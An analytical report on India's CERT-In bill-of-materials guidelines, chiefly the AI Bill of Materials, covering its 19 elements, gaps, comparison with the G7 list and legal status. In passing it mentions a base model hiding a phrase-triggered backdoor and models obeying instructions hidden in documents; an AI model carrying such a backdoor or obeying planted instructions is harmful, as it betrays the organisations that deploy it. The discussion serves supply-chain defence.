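# CERT-In's bill of materials guidelines and the AI Bill of Materials

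## What CERT-In published in 2024 and 2025

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-In, is India's national agency for handling cyber incidents. It is part of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and has operated since January 2004, according to *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (ICERT)*, a page on the government's Digital India site. Section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000 gives CERT-In its mandate. Most of its work is operational. In 2025 it handled more than 2.9 million incidents and issued 1,530 alerts, according to *CERT-In* (2026), a background note from the government's Press Information Bureau.

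CERT-In also writes technical guidance for other organisations. On 3 October 2024 it issued *Technical Guidelines on Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which covers structured lists of the components in a piece of software. Version 2.0, *Technical Guidelines on SBOM, QBOM & CBOM, AIBOM, HBOM*, is dated 9 July 2025 and extends the idea to AI systems, cryptography, quantum systems and hardware. Both versions are meant for government bodies, the public sector, essential services, and companies that export software or sell software services, though how far they bind any of these is disputed.

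CERT-In also works with other governments on software bills of materials. It is one of eighteen organisations behind the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's (CISA's) joint statement, *A Shared Vision of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Cybersecurity* (2025). It also co-wrote CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, an international baseline published on 29 July 2026.

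### What an SBOM is for

Developers build much of a program from existing libraries, databases and servers, which contain further parts of their own. When someone finds a flaw in one of these parts, every organisation that runs a product containing it may be affected, often without knowing the part is there. A Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) lists a product's components, along with each one's version, supplier and dependencies (the other components it needs to work).

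CERT-In illustrates the use of such a list with Log4j, a widely used logging library in which a critical flaw was discovered in December 2021. According to CERT-In, the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the library, stated within a week that the flaw was exploitable. About three weeks after the discovery, it published a full advisory with a description of the flaw, the affected versions, the maximum severity score of 10.0, and the steps to take. An organisation whose SBOMs listed Log4j could check these notices against its own records, find the affected systems and repair those first. An organisation without such records had to search its products one by one or wait for each vendor to report.

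According to CISA and its partners, a recipient should also be able to conclude that a flaw does not affect a product if the SBOM does not list the faulty component. This only works if the list is complete, and the demand for completeness causes much of the difficulty with SBOMs in practice.

The early statement in the Log4j story belongs to a type called Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX). A product can contain a flawed component and still be safe, for instance because it never runs the faulty part of the code, and a VEX statement lets the supplier tell its customers so. CERT-In wants suppliers to government to issue one after the discovery of a vulnerability, with one of four statuses for each product version:

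- not affected, so the customer need do nothing;
- affected, with recommended actions;
- fixed in the versions named;
- under investigation, with an update to follow.

A longer advisory follows the VEX statement and uses the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a standard structure for security notices. CERT-In's example gives Log4j the status "Exploitable", which is not one of the four VEX statuses. CERT-In presumably means "affected".

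### Who writes the list

CERT-In writes for three kinds of organisation: those that buy and use software, those that develop it, and the integrators or resellers that distribute it and often customise or support it. One company can belong to more than one group. A developer, for example, uses other firms' components and so receives SBOMs as well as writing them.

A scenario used in both versions shows how this works. A government organisation called GovInsights hires a company, TechGenius, to build a data analytics application, DataAnalyzer. TechGenius uses components from three suppliers. ServerSolutions provides the Apache Tomcat web server with an SBOM. DataVault provides the PostgreSQL database but has never made an SBOM for it, and MessageMaster provides the email and text-message software, Postfix and the Twilio SDK, without making an SBOM available. TechGenius writes the two missing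 SBOMs itself. It then prepares an SBOM for DataAnalyzer as a whole and delivers it to GovInsights with the application.

CERT-In says that the creator of a component should ideally write its SBOM. If the creator has not done so, the company that builds the component into its own product should write it. GovInsights must ask for a complete SBOM, and CERT-In advises buyers to put this requirement in the purchase order or contract, along with the elements they want, the delivery date and the delivery method. The buyer should then use the supplier's list to build an internal SBOM that records which staff member made it and when, and update it as patches are applied.

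How much detail each list needs is a separate matter, for which CERT-In defines five levels:

- A top-level SBOM summarises the components that a product uses directly, with their names, versions and interactions.
- An n-level SBOM goes further down, to whatever number of tiers the organisation chooses.
- A delivery SBOM covers every part, library and dependency in the package that the supplier ships.
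- A transitive SBOM includes indirect dependencies, the components on which the product's own components rely.
- A complete SBOM is an exhaustive list of all parts and dependencies in the system, with the related metadata.

These categories are not strictly ordered by level of detail, because "delivery" refers to what the supplier ships rather than to how deep the list goes. By its definition, a delivery SBOM could be as full as a complete one. CERT-In also classifies SBOMs by when they are made. The types range from a design SBOM, which lists components that may not exist yet, to a runtime SBOM, which comes from monitoring the software in operation and can include components that load only then.

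In the scenario, the SBOM for Tomcat is a delivery SBOM, the one for PostgreSQL is top-level, and the one for the messaging software is transitive. DataAnalyzer gets a complete SBOM. CERT-In does not explain how TechGenius can list every component of DataAnalyzer, which contains PostgreSQL, from a top-level summary of PostgreSQL. TechGenius could analyse PostgreSQL's code because it is open source, but with a closed-source product it might have to leave a gap in the list.

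### The 21 fields

For each component, CERT-In set out 21 data fields in 2024, and Version 2.0 keeps all of them. CERT-In gives them as one flat list. Sorted by purpose, they look like this:

| Purpose | Fields |
|---|---|
| Identifying the component | Name, version, description, supplier, origin, unique identifier |
| Placing it in the product | Dependencies |
| Managing security and upkeep | Vulnerabilities, patch status, release date, end-of-life date, criticality |
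| Respecting legal limits | Licence, usage restrictions |
| Checking and handling the files | Checksums or hashes, executable property, archive property, structured property |
| Documenting the entry | Author of the SBOM data, timestamp, comments or notes |

A checksum or hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The three "properties" record whether a component can run as a program, whether it comes as a compressed archive, and whether its data follow a defined format.

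The unique identifier is a single line of text that joins supplier, component name and version, with optional details such as the operating system. CERT-In introduced it to deal with renamed components. If another company took over Apache Tomcat and sold it under a new name, a customer searching for security notices under the old name could miss relevant ones. The customer would therefore enter the new identifier in its SBOM and keep a link to the old one.

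CERT-In's table for the GovInsights scenario fills in 19 of the 21 fields for each component, omitting the author of the SBOM data and the timestamp, but it contains errors that make it a poor model to copy. In the Apache Tomcat column, the entries from the licence downwards are off by one row, so "Apache License 2.0" appears as the component's origin, the Java Runtime Environment as its vulnerability, and a date as its criticality. A less obvious error is that all four components have different version numbers in the version field and the unique identifier. Tomcat is listed as both 9.0.41 and 9.0.71, and PostgreSQL as both 13.3 and 13.5. A person might notice the mismatch and ask about it, but a program that checks versions against a list of known flaws could return the wrong answer. CERT-In repeated the table with these errors in Version 2.0.

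The list also differs in emphasis from the international baseline that CERT-In co-wrote two years later. Nine of that baseline's 17 fields describe the SBOM document itself, including the tool that produced it and a digital signature from its author. CERT-In's 21 fields include little of this kind beyond the author and the timestamp. The baseline, from CISA and its partners, has no field for vulnerabilities, patch status or criticality, and leaves the status of known flaws to separate notices such as VEX statements. Keeping the two apart is practical because the components in a released version stay the same, while the list of flaws known in them keeps changing. CERT-In asks for both a vulnerability field in the SBOM and a separate VEX statement.

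### Formats and confidentiality

A large organisation cannot compare thousands of components with vulnerability databases by hand, so the lists must be machine-readable. CERT-In names two formats, SPDX (Software Package Data eXchange) and CycloneDX, which CISA and its partners also describe as the two in wide use. CERT-In expects organisations to rely mainly on software tools to find components, trace their dependencies, check them against databases of known flaws, and produce a new SBOM whenever the software changes.

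An accurate list of components and their weaknesses is also useful to attackers. CERT-In therefore tells organisations to maintain two versions of each SBOM, a public one without sensitive information and a private one that includes details such as vulnerabilities and goes only to authorised parties. It recommends role-based access, secure transfer, and a digital signature so that recipients can detect tampering.

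The guidelines are less clear about how much of an SBOM customers should see. In the chapter on levels, CERT-In suggests that organisations give customers a customised SBOM, keep the complete one internally, and send regular vulnerability updates. This is meant to help firms that worry about data leaks or theft of intellectual property. But in the same guidelines, CERT-In also recommends that all software supplied to government, the public sector and essential services must come with a complete SBOM. The customised version may be meant for everyone else, but CERT-In does not say so, and a supplier with trade secrets to protect could cite either passage.

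### What Version 2.0 added

The first seven chapters of the second edition repeat the 2024 text almost word for word, and three new chapters follow. *SBOMs in India* (Drukarev, 2025), an analysis for the software company FOSSA, lists the original at 40 pages. The new edition has 65.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 October 2024 | 9 July 2025 |
| Chapters | 7 | 10 |
| Inventories covered | Software | Software, cryptography, quantum systems, AI, hardware |
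| Fields for each software component | 21 | The same 21 |
| Formats for SBOMs | SPDX, CycloneDX | SPDX, CycloneDX |
| VEX spelled out as | Vulnerability Exchange Document | Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange |
| Subject of the executive summary | SBOMs | SBOMs |

The change to the name of VEX corrects a mistake, although the old wording survives in one table. The last row of the comparison matters more, since CERT-In did not rewrite the executive summary for Version 2.0. The summary still introduces a set of SBOM guidelines and describes the chapter of SBOM recommendations as the last one. An official who reads only the summary would not learn that the document also covers AI procurement. Version 2.0 was still the current edition in November 2026, when the site menu on CERT-In's *Advisories* page listed it.

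A Cryptographic Bill of Materials (CBOM) is an inventory of the cryptography that an organisation uses, and a Quantum Bill of Materials (QBOM) covers quantum devices and quantum-safe cryptography. CERT-In puts the two in one chapter as a joint basis for migration to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Common public-key systems such as RSA and Diffie-Hellman would not withstand them, because a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm can efficiently solve the mathematical problems these systems rely on. To replace these systems, an organisation first has to find out where it uses them. The QBOM has 11 elements: model name, version, vendor and origin, licence, cryptographic assets, communication protocols, hardware, software dependencies, environmental impact, vulnerabilities, and a digital signature. A further table divides cryptographic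 assets into algorithms, keys, protocols and certificates, and lists details to record for each, such as key size or certificate expiry date. For algorithms, the table includes "classical security level", the strength against ordinary computers, but has no entry for strength against quantum computers, so the user has to infer that from the algorithm's name. CERT-In also recommends that vendor contracts include penalty clauses and require quarterly progress reports attested by a senior executive, as well as a working demonstration of quantum-safe alternatives before any renewal.

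The Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) does the same job for physical equipment, from servers and network devices down to individual chips. It addresses counterfeit parts, malicious implants and dependence on risky suppliers, as well as known flaws. CERT-In's table of minimum elements has 20 rows, including the manufacturer and its location, the serial number, test results and, for integrated circuits, the generation of the manufacturing process. Supplier information and supplier location each appear twice, once for the finished product and once for the component inside it. Two pages later, CERT-In recommends that the HBOM for hardware sold to government also include the version of the firmware (the software built into a device), a criticality rating and associated vulnerabilities. None of these is in the table, so a vendor could fill in all 20 rows and still fall short of the recommendation.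 Leaving out the firmware version matters because many hardware flaws are present in some firmware releases and repaired in later ones.

The remaining new chapter introduces the AI Bill of Materials (AIBOM), a list of the models, data, software and hardware used to build, train and run an AI system.

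## What the AI Bill of Materials asks organisations to document

CERT-In gives four reasons to keep an AIBOM: security, transparency, compliance and risk management. The security argument is the same as for SBOMs, applied to the parts of an AI system. CERT-In expects a record of components, algorithms and data sources to improve transparency by helping people understand how a model makes decisions, and so hold someone accountable for it. An organisation can also use the record to show that it complies with data-protection law, and to find dependencies and points of failure that need a back-up plan.

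CERT-In's promise of "full visibility into how AI models are built and operate" is optimistic, because a list of parts explains little about why a model gives a particular answer. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, argue for AIBOMs but concede that such a list cannot fully capture a system's state or behaviour at a given moment, since modern systems call outside tools and look up new data as they run. CERT-In also promises "real-time insights" into components, but these will only be as current as the last update to the list.

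### The 19 minimum elements

CERT-In sets out 19 elements in a single table. Sorted by subject, they are:

| Subject | Elements |
|---|---|
| Model identity | Model name, model version, model type, model developer, model licensing information |
| Data | Data source, data sets |
| Software and hardware | Software dependencies, ML models and algorithms, hardware |
| Performance and use | Model performance metrics, input, output, intended usage, out-of-scope usage, environmental impact |
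| Security | Security requirements, vulnerabilities, attestations |

The identity elements include the model's type, which is a category such as text generation or image classification, and a licensing entry that covers the model "and any components used". The name is supposed to serve as a unique identifier, but Friedman and Leiserson advise against relying on it alone because organisations reuse and abbreviate model names. The table has no equivalent of the unique identifier that CERT-In gives software components.

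Software dependencies are everything needed to run the model, from the operating system to third-party libraries. "ML Models and Algorithms", the broadest entry in the table, covers the machine learning models and algorithms in the system, along with their decision-making processes, input handling and learning mechanisms. A supplier could answer with one line or a technical report. The hardware entry covers the processors, storage and memory required to run the model but not the equipment used to train it, although an AIBOM is meant to cover training too.

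CERT-In suggests accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score as measures of performance. Precision is the share of the model's positive results that are correct, recall is the share of the true cases that it finds, and F1 combines the two. These measures suit a model that sorts things into categories, such as a spam filter, but are harder to apply to a chatbot, whose answers can be partly right. CERT-In does not ask which test produced the figures, so a buyer may be unable to compare two suppliers' figures.

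Input and output are the kinds of data the model takes in and produces. The supplier must also describe the model's intended uses and the uses customers should avoid. Environmental impact includes the energy use and carbon footprint of training and deployment, but the guidelines don't specify a unit or method of calculation.

In the security group, "Security Requirements" means the encryption and access controls that protect model data and user information. "Vulnerabilities" means known flaws in the components, with severity ratings and references such as CVE identifiers, the numbers a public catalogue gives to software flaws. CVE identifiers work better for a faulty library than for a weakness in the model itself, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in a document, which may have no CVE number. The last element, an attestation, is a digital signature for "the model or AIBOM". A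 signature on the AIBOM shows that nobody has altered the list, but it is not evidence about the model file.

### Data Source and Data Sets

Only two of the 19 elements cover training data, even though it largely determines what a model can do and what it gets wrong. The data may also contain personal information or copyrighted work.

"Data Source" is the origin or source of the training data. CERT-In's examples are proprietary datasets, publicly available datasets, real-time data and synthetic (artificially generated) data, which are kinds of data rather than places or organisations. A developer that trained a model on billions of web pages could write "publicly available datasets" and match one of the examples exactly, but the buyer would learn almost nothing. The text also allows a buyer to read "origin" more strictly and expect the names of the websites, archives or companies.

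The "Data Sets" element is more specific. The supplier must give information about the datasets used in training, including their names, versions, formats and limitations, such as a set of medical records coming only from city hospitals. If someone later finds poisoned or unlawful material in a dataset, the buyer can use the names and versions to check which of its models were trained on it. CERT-In adds that this element ensures compliance with privacy and licensing rules. That seems wrong, since the description does not mention a dataset's licence or whether it contains personal data. A buyer can look these up by name if the dataset is public, but not if it is private.

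Neither element covers how the data were collected or how the developer cleaned, filtered and labelled them. Both are also limited to training, so they leave out the data used to test the model and the documents that many chatbots search before answering. Friedman and Leiserson would include datasets for all of these purposes.

Their memo also helps to show which omissions are reasonable. Friedman and Leiserson judge how easily a supplier could complete each possible dataset field. They consider name, version, licence and sensitivity (for example, whether the data are personal or classified) achievable now. They rate origin and processing history as harder, because large datasets mix material from many sources and a later user may not know what an earlier one removed. By this measure, CERT-In asks for one of the harder items, origin, and leaves out two of the easier ones, licence and sensitivity.

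Some of the information for an AIBOM may be missing. Many of the largest commercial model developers treat their training data as a trade secret, according to Friedman and Leiserson, who would keep the training data field anyway and have the supplier record a "known unknown". The 2026 SBOM baseline from CISA and its partners goes further by requiring an SBOM's author to state whether they do not know a piece of information or are withholding it. CERT-In includes known unknowns in its SBOM practices but gives no rule for gaps in an AIBOM.

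### What buyers and suppliers should do

CERT-In follows the table with 13 recommendations and six best practices. The central one is that all AI systems supplied to government, the public sector and essential services must come with an AIBOM. Buyers should put this requirement into all AI-related procurement. They must also maintain AIBOMs for the systems they already use and those they develop themselves. This could be the larger job, because a department that bought a fraud-detection model in 2021 would now need an AIBOM for it, perhaps from a vendor whose contract didn't require one.

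The recommendation on content is narrower. CERT-In says that AIBOMs for government and public-sector bodies must include the specified elements, but does not mention essential services there. A supplier to a private hospital could therefore argue that it must provide an AIBOM but need not include all 19 elements. The omission may just be loose drafting.

As with SBOMs, the buyer should develop an internal AIBOM from the supplier's list. The buyer's security team then uses it in routine vulnerability management and connects it to vulnerability databases, CERT-In's alerts and the supplier's notices. The internal AIBOM is also a good place to record the buyer's changes, such as a database it has connected to the system. CERT-In recommends regular audits of the process, and updates whenever a model or component changes.

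After someone discovers a flaw, the developer or integrator should issue a VEX statement for the model, using the same four statuses as for other software. The "fixed" status is harder to apply to models. A new release of a library usually removes a flaw completely, and a test can confirm this. But if a model reveals personal data in response to certain questions, retraining it or adding a filter may only make this happen less often. CERT-In does not explain whether such a model counts as fixed or still affected.

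CERT-In's best practices include generating AIBOMs automatically and starting with high-priority or high-risk models. This is sensible for an organisation with dozens of models, but CERT-In sets no deadline for the rest.

### An invented example: a ministry's chatbot

In a hypothetical example, a ministry buys a chatbot to answer citizens' questions about pensions. The supplier downloaded an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) for others to use. It then fine-tuned this base model, training it further on a smaller dataset of 40,000 exchanges from the ministry's telephone helpline. Before answering a question, the chatbot searches a collection of current pension rules.

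| Element | What the supplier can enter | What only the base model's developer may know | What the text leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, version, developer | Its own name and version for the fine-tuned model; its company name | Nothing further | Whether to name the base model and its developer too |
| Model type, input, output | Text generation, with text in and text out | Nothing further | Nothing important |
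| Licensing | The base model's published licence and its own terms | Terms on which it obtained the training data | Whether "components" include datasets |
| Software dependencies, hardware | Libraries, search software, servers | Nothing further | Nothing important |
| ML models and algorithms | The base model and the fine-tuning method | Unpublished details of the original training | How much detail is enough |
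| Performance metrics | Results on a test set of pension questions | Unpublished test results | Which tests to use |
| Data source | The ministry's helpline | Where the original training data came from | Whether a category such as "public" is enough |
| Data sets | Name, version, format and limits of the helpline data | The same details for the original datasets | Whether the base model's data count |
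| Intended and out-of-scope usage | General pension questions; no decisions on individual claims | Nothing further | Whether to repeat the base model's own restrictions |
| Environmental impact | Energy for fine-tuning and running the chatbot | Energy for the original training | Method and unit |
| Security requirements | Encryption and access controls | Nothing further | Nothing important |
| Vulnerabilities | Known software flaws and weaknesses found in its own tests | Weaknesses it found but did not publish | Whether model behaviour counts |
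| Attestations | A signature on the AIBOM or on the fine-tuned model | Nothing further | Which of the two to sign |

The supplier can enter something for every element. The open-weight base model makes this easier, because the supplier can run its own tests on the file and read the published documentation. Software can do part of the work. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used a tool that takes the address of a model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and converts the public information there into an AIBOM. But developers can release a model's weights without releasing its training data, and no tool can extract details they never published.

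A more basic problem, visible in the last column, is that CERT-In does not define "the model". If the supplier takes it to mean the fine-tuned model, it can name itself as developer, write "proprietary dataset" under data source and list only the helpline records, and all of these entries would be true. If researchers then discovered that the base model contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a certain phrase sets off, the ministry would search its AIBOMs for the base model's name and find nothing, even though the chatbot is affected, which is the same problem organisations had with Log4j. The ministry could protect itself by requiring in the contract that the supplier name the base model under "ML Models and Algorithms".

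### Gaps in the list

The AI Bill of Materials has no separate element for the base model, and CERT-In covers lineage, a model's history, only as a best practice. It recommends that organisations track model versions, retraining, modifications and enhancements. The pension chatbot's supplier could keep a complete record of all these, from its own version 1.0 onwards, without naming the model it started from.

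The AIBOM also has no element for a file hash, although CERT-In's SBOM fields include one. With a hash, the ministry could check that the model on its servers is the same file that the supplier tested. A signature on the model would also allow this check, but the supplier may choose to sign the AIBOM instead. In its *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), CERT-In tells organisations to validate the provenance and integrity of their models, but the 19 elements are of limited help in doing so.

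The AIBOM also lacks fields for its own author and date, which the SBOM includes. Without them, a ministry with two AIBOMs for the same chatbot may not know which is current or whom to ask about an error.

Under the 2026 baseline from CISA and its partners, an SBOM for AI software should contain the normal minimum elements, which include a hash, author, timestamp and dependency relationships. An ordinary SBOM could therefore fill these gaps, but CERT-In does not mention SBOMs in the AIBOM chapter, and a supplier might conclude that one list replaces the other. Even a supplier that delivers both could leave out the weights, because the baseline defines the hash as that of an executable component and lets authors exclude files that are not code, and a file of weights is mostly numbers. Suppliers already have a format for recording details of models, as *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the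 Wild* (2025) describes an extension of SPDX with 36 new fields for datasets, models and their provenance.

CERT-In asks for too much when it advises organisations to include "detailed scripts, model weights, and configuration settings" in the AIBOM so that others can reproduce results. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy and run it, and elsewhere in the chapter CERT-In recommends encryption and access controls to protect sensitive model information. This hardly matters for the base model in the example, since its weights are already public, but the fine-tuned weights are the supplier's product and might reveal details from the helpline records. Weights can also run to many gigabytes, which is impractical for a document that buyers are supposed to exchange and search. A link to the file, with a hash and restricted access, would serve the same purpose.

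### The G7's "SBOM for AI"

The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries were working on the same problem at the time. In June 2025, a month before Version 2.0, they published a concept paper, BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) (BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency). The detailed list followed on 12 May 2026, when the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence – Minimum Elements*. It has 50 elements in seven groups, which the agencies call clusters:

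| Cluster | Number of elements | Examples | Nearest AIBOM elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author, date and signature of the list itself | Attestations, in part |
| System level properties | 9 | Components, flow of data between them | Input, output, intended usage |
| Models | 13 | Identifier, hash, training methods, licence | Model identity, ML models and algorithms |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Provenance, sensitivity, hash, licence | Data source, data sets |
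| Infrastructure | 2 | Software dependencies, link to an HBOM | Software dependencies, hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications | Security requirements, vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, uptime | Performance metrics, in part |

The largest difference is in data. Under provenance alone, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group includes the sources, the creator, the method of collection, and the cleaning and labelling steps. Its dataset elements apply to the model's whole life cycle, so they also cover test data. It also covers the AI system beyond the model, with elements for the system's components and for how data move between them and to outside services. In the pension example, the ministry would learn that the chatbot searches a collection of rules, and whether the helpline records contain personal data.

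The base model would probably appear too, but not in its own element, because the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group puts lineage under "Model description", with capabilities and limitations. Friedman and Leiserson prefer a separate field for lineage. They also distinguish a model's supplier from the organisation that originally created it, which would settle whom to name as the developer of a fine-tuned model.

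CERT-In's shorter list includes a few elements that the G7's lacks, including environmental impact and out-of-scope usage. The closest G7 equivalents to out-of-scope usage are a model's intended application area and known limitations. CERT-In also asks for ordinary quality measures such as accuracy, while the G7's performance indicators concern security and operation. CERT-In wants known vulnerabilities listed in the AIBOM itself, while the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group wants a link to a database. Neither list has an element for how independently an AI system can act. The G7 agencies considered one and decided against it, partly because jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in other ways.

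Friedman and Leiserson object to the G7's use of the term "minimum elements". In the original American SBOM guidance of 2021, the term meant elements considered necessary, but the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group describes its own as "not mandatory". CERT-In, by contrast, writes that AIBOMs for government must include its elements. Friedman and Leiserson also find some G7 entries, such as security controls, too open-ended for suppliers to complete consistently. CERT-In's list has the same problem, for example in its entry for "ML Models and Algorithms".

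India is not in the G7, and CERT-In did not help issue either G7 paper. But it worked with agencies from every G7 country except the United Kingdom on the general SBOM baseline of July 2026. In that baseline, CISA and its partners cite CERT-In's Version 2.0 as an example of international work on bills of materials, but refer readers to the G7 paper for fields specific to AI. A supplier that sells to governments in both India and the G7 could start from the G7 list, which is longer, and add the Indian elements on environmental impact, out-of-scope usage and model performance.

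## Whether the guidelines are voluntary or binding in practice

Lawyers and consultants disagree about whether CERT-In's guidelines are legally binding. The Indian law firm AZB & Partners called Version 2.0 voluntary and "not legally binding" in *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025). The consultancy KPMG wrote that the guidelines "mandate" SBOM practices across key digital sectors in *SBOM in India's Regulatory Landscape* (2025). Another law firm, Khaitan & Co, described them as "not mandatory across the board" but a sign of where regulation is heading in *CERT-In's Expanded BOM Guidelines* (2025). A supplier that refuses to hand over an SBOM would be breaking a rule on KPMG's reading, but would only risk losing the sale on AZB's.

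### The case for each reading

CERT-In has the power to issue binding orders. On 28 April 2022 it issued Directions under section 70B of the Information Technology Act, which require service providers, data centres, companies and government bodies to report certain cyber incidents within six hours of noticing them. As Khaitan & Co points out, the Directions do not require anyone to submit a bill of materials. The recommendations in CERT-In's Version 2.0 do not cite that power, and they have no start date or official penalty. This strongly supports AZB's reading, which the firm repeated in a second article, *CERT-In's Technical Guidelines on SBOM, QBOM and CBOM, AIBOM and HBOM* (2025).

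AZB & Partners calls the guidelines voluntary, but writes in the same article that the AIBOM "mandates" disclosure of models and datasets. The article's list of AIBOM elements includes training settings, data-preparation techniques and the results of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model fail). None of these is among CERT-In's 19 elements, so a client that drafted a contract from this list would ask for more than CERT-In does.

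There is a reasonable practical argument for KPMG's word "mandate", though KPMG does not set out a legal one. CERT-In writes that software and AI systems supplied to government "must" come with an inventory, and a supplier that depends on government contracts can't easily refuse. KPMG also points to the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) and the Reserve Bank of India, which have issued SBOM requirements or advice for the firms they supervise. A software company that sells to a bank may therefore get the same request from several sources, and may not care much which of them has legal force.

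Khaitan & Co's position rests partly on CERT-In's power to ask for technical documentation when it investigates an incident. A bill of materials can help show which component the attacker exploited, so a company that ignored the voluntary guidelines might struggle to answer a compulsory request. Khaitan & Co also predicted in July 2025 that bills of materials might soon form part of incident reporting. That had not happened by June 2026, when CERT-In's *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements for Original Equipment Manufacturers* (2026) restated the six-hour rule without adding a bill of materials to it.

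### "Encouraged", "should" and "must"

Both sides can quote CERT-In. In the executive summary, CERT-In says that departments and organisations "are encouraged" to make SBOMs a mandatory part of buying and developing software. In the recommendations it uses stronger verbs, and they differ from one type of inventory to the next:

| Instruction | SBOM | CBOM and QBOM | AIBOM | HBOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
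| Buyers require the inventory in procurement | should | shall | should | should |
| Suppliers provide it with the product | must | must | must | must |
| Buyers maintain it for systems in use | must | must | must | must |
| Suppliers issue a VEX statement after a flaw is found | should | must | should | must |
| The inventory follows a standard format | should | shall | should | should |

In legal drafting, "must" and "shall" usually mark a duty and "should" marks advice. CERT-In probably did not choose the words with that much care. There is no obvious reason why a supplier must issue a VEX statement about a weak encryption algorithm but only should issue one about a compromised AI model. All of these instructions also appear under the heading "Recommendations", which would be unusual if they were legal duties.

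One way to reconcile the wording is to read the "encouraged" passage as CERT-In advising departments to impose a requirement on their suppliers. A department may decline, but if it follows the advice, the inventory becomes compulsory for whoever wins the contract. The second row of the table then describes the result of following the first. This reading fits the text fairly well, though it awkwardly makes the "must" addressed to suppliers depend on a "should" addressed to buyers. If a ministry leaves the requirement out of its contract, CERT-In provides no other way to make the supplier comply.

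AZB's reading of the text is the better one for AI systems, because the "must" for AIBOMs comes under "Recommendations" and has no legal power behind it. A strict reader could say that this "must" is unqualified, since the "encouraged" passage dates from 2024 and covers only SBOMs.

### How a contract turns advice into a duty

In the earlier hypothetical example, the ministry with the pension chatbot could require in its tender that the winning bidder deliver an AIBOM with all 19 elements, in SPDX or CycloneDX, and update it whenever the model changes. Once the supplier signs the contract, it must deliver the AIBOM whether or not the guidelines themselves are binding. If it doesn't, the ministry can use the remedies in the contract, such as withholding payment.

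The supplier will want the same promise from companies whose components it uses, because it can't list what they don't disclose. Khaitan & Co calls this a "cascading model of compliance", in which the expectations reach subcontractors that don't deal directly with government. The firm advises businesses to write bill-of-materials obligations into contracts, secure a right to see the documentation, and include indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses) in case a vendor fails to comply.

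CERT-In gives buyers less guidance on getting adequate bills of materials from vendors for AI than for ordinary software. In its SBOM best practices, it tells organisations to obtain assurances from vendors that their SBOMs are accurate, complete and up to date, and to back these assurances with contracts. The AIBOM chapter has no equivalent. A ministry that asked only for "an AIBOM" could receive one with little detail and have little ground for complaint.

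Contracts also bind only the parties that sign them, so the developer of the chatbot's base model has no contractual obligation to the ministry. Contracts for older AI systems may not mention AIBOMs. KPMG suggests amending existing contracts to add SBOM clauses, and a buyer could do the same for AIBOMs, but the vendor would have to agree and could ask for more money.

In July 2025, AZB & Partners expected departments to start requiring such disclosures from their suppliers, and expected the practice to spread to private contracts. The best evidence for that forecast would be tenders that make an AIBOM a condition of bidding, or a dispute with a supplier that failed to deliver one. The 2025 articles by AZB and Khaitan & Co cite neither, but this is weak evidence about current practice because they all appeared within three months of Version 2.0.

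### What the financial and power regulators require

SEBI supervises stock exchanges, brokers and mutual funds, among others. Its Cybersecurity and Cyber Resilience Framework of 20 August 2024 is the clearest case of a binding SBOM duty in India. According to Khaitan & Co, regulated firms must obtain SBOMs for all software used in core and critical business operations. KPMG adds that the duty covers existing critical systems as well as new purchases, and that firms must update the SBOM with every change to the software. It also says that a firm that can't generate an SBOM for an old system must document a plan for managing the risk. CERT-In's own recommendations don't include this exception.

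The duty SEBI imposes does not come from CERT-In, though. KPMG describes the regulators' rules as a sector-specific enactment of CERT-In's vision, but SEBI published its framework six weeks before CERT-In published the first version of its guidelines. SEBI requires a minimum of nine fields, according to CyberNX, a company that sells SBOM software, while CERT-In has 21, so a broker could satisfy SEBI with a list that leaves out many of CERT-In's fields.

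The Reserve Bank's position is less clear. KPMG says in its foreword that a Reserve Bank circular of November 2024 is "compelling" the inclusion of SBOMs, but in its summary of the rules it says the Reserve Bank "advises" regulated entities to adopt CERT-In's guidelines. The circular's title, Advisory No. 11/2024, fits the second description better. A bank would still be unwise to ignore the advisory, because the Reserve Bank supervises it and can ask how it responded. In practice, an advisory from a supervisor probably carries more weight than CERT-In's guidelines do alone.

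KPMG also lists a CBOM, the inventory of cryptography, among the Reserve Bank's requests. But the advisory it cites concerns SBOMs, and CERT-In did not add the CBOM to its guidelines until July 2025. Either the Reserve Bank asked for one independently or KPMG took the item from another source.

For electricity companies, KPMG's evidence does not support its claim that Indian regulations mandate SBOMs. The rules it summarises would require companies to buy from trusted sources or test products for malware and hardware trojans (malicious circuits hidden in equipment). They also call for checks on individual components, which KPMG describes as "aligning with SBOM principles", but a company can check components without obtaining a list of them from the supplier. KPMG's source is an October 2021 draft by the Central Electricity Authority, the power sector's technical body, and a draft regulation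 creates no duty until the authority issues it in final form.

None of this requires anyone to provide an AIBOM. SEBI's framework and the Reserve Bank's advisory both predate CERT-In's AIBOM chapter, and KPMG's summary of the sector rules contains no AIBOM requirement. An AI system is still software, so a broker that relies on a fraud-detection model for critical operations would need an SBOM for it. That SBOM would show the libraries the model runs on but could leave out its training data, the main thing an AIBOM adds.

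Regulators may close this gap. In mid-2025 SEBI was consulting on guidelines for the responsible use of AI in securities markets, according to Khaitan & Co. A general AI law could also require AIBOMs, but India had no comprehensive AI law as of *Cybersecurity 2026* (Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya, 2026).

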